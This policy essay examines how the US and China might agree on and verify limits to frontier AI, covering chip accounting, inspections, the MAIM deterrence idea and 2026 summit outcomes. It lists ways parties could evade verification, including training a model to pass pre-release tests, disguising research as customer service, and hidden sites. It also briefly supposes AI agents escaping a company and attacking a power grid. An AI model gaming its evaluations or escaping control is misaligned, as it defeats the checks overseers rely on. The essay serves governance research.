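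How much the United States needs an agreement depends on how long alignment will take. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, discusses Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than that lead, which would probably require a deal with China.

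The extra year or two Amodei hopes for is longer than even the larger estimates of the American lead. Unless Chinese developers slow down considerably when they have less to copy, his plan needs China's cooperation for part of the delay.

### Three tiers

In September Amodei sorted possible agreements with China into tiers. The easiest would ban narrow dangerous uses of AI, the next would require testing before release, and the hardest would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

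| Agreement | What someone has to observe | Who could observe it | How a country might cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a dangerous use, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons | What military software can do without a person's approval | Mainly the country itself, with foreign spies and defectors as a check | Install software that can act alone and deny it |
| Testing before release | Whether a model passed, and whether the released model is the one that passed | National institutes, or testers both sides accept | Train the model to pass, or use it secretly without releasing it |
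| Speed limit on self-improvement | How much computing power goes into AI research, and which models do the research | Inspectors inside data centres and companies | Disguise research as customer service, or move it to a hidden site |

The easiest agreement for rival countries to sign is a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but it is nearly impossible to verify. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed this principle in November 2024, but neither offered to show the other his command system. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia admitted only in 1992. Unverified bans work better when governments have little desire to do what is banned. The nuclear promise is probably safer for that reason, because governments have their own reasons not to hand their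 arsenals to software.

Part of the technology needed to verify testing before release already exists. A tester can compute a hash of the model and later compare it with the hash of the released version. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the model's weights. If the hashes match, the released model is the one that was tested, though the test itself may still have been poor.

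The two countries would also start from unequal positions. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without asking. Chinese officials would need permission to examine an American company's weights, and the company would worry about theft.

A speed limit addresses the danger of a runaway race most directly, but it is the most intrusive of the three. AI agents doing research use a data centre much as agents writing software for a paying customer do, so inspectors who only counted chips or measured electricity could not tell them apart.

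### Finding the buildings and counting the chips

Two long studies in 2025 worked out how governments might check such promises. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, concluded that even highly hostile countries could check several kinds of agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, described six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features built into chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. A country that defeated one approach would still have to get past the others. However, Baker and colleagues warned that nobody had yet built or stress-tested much of the equipment.

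Inspectors would start by finding the large data centres. A site with 100,000 H100 chips draws roughly 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use, and it has to get rid of the heat. Satellite images can show the cooling equipment and power lines, which is how Epoch AI studied Horinger. The United States and the Soviet Union set a diplomatic precedent in 1972, when they promised not to interfere with the satellites that checked their missile agreements.

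A country might hide a smaller site in a mine or an ordinary factory. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁷ operations, the threshold in Forethought's draft treaty. An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 100,000 of them would reach the limit in about 290 days, while a hidden site with 10,000 would take nearly eight years.

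That is reassuring until researchers find ways to train with less computing power. If efficiency triples every year, close to Epoch AI's estimate for the recent past, then in two years the same hidden site could train an equally capable model in about 320 days. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict the research that makes training more efficient.

The next step is to account for the chips. So few companies make advanced chips that inspectors could record each one at the factory and later check that it is where its owner says it is. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1 per cent of the chips on a register are missing, 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

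Spot checks cannot find a chip that was never on the register, and many would be missing from it today. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. China would have to declare chips that American law bars it from having, so the United States would probably need to offer an amnesty. Inspectors would also need access to the factories that make Huawei's chips, and the more chips China makes itself, the more that access matters.

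### Checking a computation without seeing the secrets

Inspectors also need to know what a chip is doing, which its location does not reveal. A developer could keep a log of its work and give inspectors hashes of the log, the code and the successive versions of the model. Like sealed envelopes, the hashes hide the contents but keep the developer from changing them unnoticed. The inspectors pick a few stretches of the log at random. The developer loads the data for those stretches onto a computer that both sides have examined and that has no outside connection. The computer repeats the work and reports only whether the results match.

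Checking 300 random entries would probably catch a developer that had falsified 1 per cent of its log. It would be harder to find a computer that both governments trust to rerun the logged work, because each would suspect the other of tampering with it. Even honest reruns can give slightly different results, since chips round numbers in different ways. A developer might also leave some work out of the log, so inspectors would need meters on the power supply or network cables to show when the chips were busy.

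Inspectors could use a cruder method that reveals fewer secrets, which is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, while a model can answer customers' questions on a small group, so a data centre with slow connections between groups could serve customers but not train a large model. This idea was more promising when training and use were more distinct. Reinforcement learning now consists largely of models producing answers, and automated research consists of agents working, so both could continue to some extent despite slow connections.

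Chips could also provide evidence of how they are being used. Nvidia's H100 can already sign a statement about the software it is running, but this feature wasn't designed to withstand an owner who attacks the hardware. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract the secret keys behind such statements from server processors. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) estimated that developing chips secure enough for hostile settings could take up to four years. Older chips would remain in use after that, but their share of the world's AI computing power would shrink each year. If the total doubled annually, they would make up an eighth of it after three years.

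| Method | What is possible now | What still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power data | Finding large sites and estimating their capacity | Finding small or buried ones |
| Chip accounting | Factory records, serial numbers and spot checks | A complete register that includes smuggled and Chinese-made chips |
| Repeating computations | Hashes and reruns between parties that trust the equipment | Equipment that two hostile governments both trust |
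| Reports from chips | Signed statements about software | Protection against the chip's owner |
| Inspectors and informants | Visits, interviews and confidential reporting lines | Legal rights of entry, and safety for people who talk |

Human inspectors are the most familiar part of the system, and they are cheap by the standards of the AI industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spends roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget to check more than 1,300 nuclear sites, while a single large AI data centre can cost tens of billions of dollars. Rivals have also let each other station inspectors permanently. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors lived outside one in Utah.

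Informants can reveal sites that inspectors don't know about. In 2002, for example, an Iranian exile group exposed the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. An AI treaty could offer engineers a secure way to contact inspectors, and asylum for themselves and their families. China and the United States both punish people who reveal state secrets, so they would have to make an exception.

AI may make it harder to rely on insiders to expose secret projects. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year. With 500 people, the chance that at least one does so is about 92 per cent. If AI agents do most of the work and only 20 people know about the project, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

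### What inspectors missed in Iraq

In the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, about twice a year. They counted the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it all there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb in other buildings on the same site and elsewhere in the country. The inspectors had no practical way to look in those buildings, because their job was to check that nobody had diverted the declared material.

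A country that wanted to evade a limit on AI training might use an inefficient method that inspectors weren't looking for, such as spreading a run over many small sites. Iraq used such a method to enrich uranium. After it lost the Gulf War in 1991, it had to let inspectors go almost anywhere, and that June a team photographed trucks carrying large magnets away from a military base. The magnets belonged to calutrons, enrichment machines that the Manhattan Project had used and that most specialists considered obsolete.

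Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a stronger set of inspection rules. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including factories that make parts for enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and take dust samples, which can reveal traces of enriched uranium. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force.

An AI agreement should start with rules like these, because inspectors who could visit only declared data centres would repeat the mistake made at Tuwaitha. But computation leaves no residue that a swab could detect after a developer has moved a model elsewhere and wiped the machines, so AI inspectors would have to depend more on chip records and informants than nuclear inspectors do.

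Catching a country breaking an agreement doesn't guarantee that it will comply. In 1992, IAEA samples showed that North Korea had misreported its plutonium. After a decade of bargaining and broken deals, North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had years of warning from inspectors but could not agree on an effective response, and under an AI treaty they might have only months.

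### The ozone treaty

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows how much governments can do without an enforcer. Every UN member has joined it, and together they have phased out about 99 per cent of the main chemicals it controls. The treaty restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. It also gave poorer countries more time to comply, and from the early 1990s a fund helped them pay for substitutes.

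The United States had strong selfish reasons to join the Montreal Protocol. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites a government analysis that estimated the American benefits at about $1.4 trillion, even if the United States cut its emissions alone, against costs of about $21 billion. A country in that position isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. AI developers and their governments expect large gains from going faster, so restraint looks much less attractive to them.

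Scientists and campaigners also uncovered serious cheating on the treaty in China. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical used to make foam, had risen unexpectedly since 2012. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and campaigners found factories there that admitted using it. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply. No other country had to force China to act, though the evidence was public and embarrassing.

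Scientists could detect violations of the Montreal Protocol because CFC-11 drifts across borders, where anyone can measure it. A secret training run produces no comparable trace. But the protocol's incentives would be easier to copy. The United States and its allies could offer China advanced chips only if it accepted inspections. Amodei wants to pursue coordination while "holding the line on export controls", which keeps the chips available as leverage, but he doesn't say when he would offer them.

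### Washington and Beijing

In late September 2026, Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list of the results. The seventh item is a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced the same two measures and said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list uses the term "AI" instead. Berkowitz also notes that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report.

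The channel could still be useful. If AI agents escaped from a company in one country and attacked a power grid in the other, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But such channels have failed before when China chose not to answer. In February 2023, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

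The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These promises differ, since a drone that chose its own target would break the first but might not break the second.

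Bessent gave this account in a television interview. Neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agreement still goes further than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons, because it covers other uses of force.

The chip dispute continued throughout. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls, including those on rented chips. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military understanding. That may be true of a ban that requires neither side to give up much, but it is less likely to be true of a speed limit, because China would be accepting a limit on its AI research while the United States was openly trying to keep it behind.

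### The United Nations and the safety institutes

At the UN, many more countries are talking about AI, but the talks are further from the companies. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) describes the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought 170 countries to Geneva in July. A separate UN panel of 40 experts also presented there its first assessment of the evidence. Finlay and her co-author, the Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes Zamora, complain that the scientists and diplomats have no formal way to work together, and want the UN to create one before the next dialogue in May 2027.

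The UN gives a voice to countries that have no frontier developers but would suffer from a disaster, though it cannot give them much power over the United States and China. The United States opposed the scientific panel in February, when the General Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a General Assembly process on verification, and eventually a body that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The process could begin without American or Chinese approval, but the restrictions would need both, for the same reasons that the Baruch Plan failed.

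On a smaller scale, nine countries and the European Union launched a network of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. A year later, the network renamed itself to emphasize measurement and evaluation. Its members run joint tests to see whether teams in different countries get the same result from the same model. A treaty that required testing before release would need those results to match. China was not a founding member, although it set up its own counterpart to these institutes in 2025, so the network does not include both of the main rivals.

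### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the great powers may restrain each other without a treaty. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect a government to sabotage a rival's AI project if it sees that the project could soon let the rival dominate the world. The government might begin with spying, then corrupt a training run, hack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. If every country knows that its rivals can do this, none can expect to win by racing. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

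The proposal has the advantage of not requiring a signed agreement. It also accounts for what China would do as it saw itself losing, which many plans for an American victory leave out. Bauschard makes a similar point, citing a warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but a dangerous training run looks much like any other. Nuclear retaliation would destroy the attacker's country, whereas sabotage might delay a developer by only a few months. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, added that a government watching data centres could miss a breakthrough in algorithms, so it might strike too late or attack a project that posed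 no threat. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered that rivals could clarify what would provoke an attack, and that the alternatives were worse.

Deterrence seems too unreliable to be the main plan, but governments can't simply do without it. Any country that could attack a rival's data centres will consider doing so if it is frightened enough. Verification would make an attack less likely, because a government that could see its rival keeping to a limit would have less reason to attack out of suspicion.

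### Which country goes first

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) sets out the AI Futures Project's preferred route, an ambitious international effort to control the pace of frontier AI development. Countries would coordinate before any of them seriously regulated its own developers. In August, Lifland and colleagues thought it might be better in practice to start with domestic regulation. The United States could begin with a rule such as the nine-month wait before companies use a new model for AI research, then try to extend it to China. American limits would also slow China somewhat, because its companies would have less to copy.

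By December Lifland went further, proposing that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

If the United States paused first, it would be taking one of the leaps of faith that Hadshar's imagined adults might take, and it could break the deadlock in which each side waits for the other. It would also lose part of its lead during negotiations, which gives China a reason to prolong them. Announcing an end date for the pause would limit that loss. The pause could also give verification researchers time to test their equipment on American data centres, so that the United States could show China an inspection system it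 had already accepted itself.

Lifland also mentions a stricter treaty, drafted in 2025 by researchers at MIRI. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. It would also require owners to put any cluster of more than 16 H100s under monitoring. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring, would take about five years to reach the training limit, which leaves a large margin against cheating. But the treaty would also restrict AI research itself, and its limits would apply to universities and small companies as well as frontier developers.

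### Waiting for a disaster

Governments may not accept anything so demanding until something goes badly wrong. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) call cooperation on AI "near impossible" at present. They expect durable rules to emerge only when a crisis makes inaction worse for politicians than coordination. Their examples are financial markets frozen by AI failures, autonomous weapons that provoke a deadly response, and a failure that shows people have much less control over a model than they thought.

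The incidents of 2026 offer some support for this. The American companies changed their behaviour after the attack on Hugging Face, and the two governments agreed on an incident channel two months later. The attack did very little lasting damage, which suggests that a crisis doesn't always have to be a catastrophe to prompt action. But a disaster might equally push the countries apart. If an AI system caused a blackout in Shanghai, Chinese officials might suspect an American attack before they considered an accident.

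Chatham House argues that governments should draft treaties, connect their technical experts and open back-channels now, because crises rarely produce new arrangements and more often put existing plans into effect. For example, five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours, and another on emergency help. They could move so quickly largely because the IAEA had published guidelines on both subjects in the two years before the accident, though few governments had shown much interest in making them binding.

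Preparation matters even more for verification. Diplomats might write a treaty in five months, but inventing and installing secure chips would take longer. Engineers can test monitoring equipment before any government promises to use it. The first trials would cost little enough that one country or a few companies could pay for them. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for roughly this kind of work.

Some of the preparation needs no engineering. For example, American and Chinese officials could write down which AI incidents each country must report through the new channel, how soon, and to whom. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
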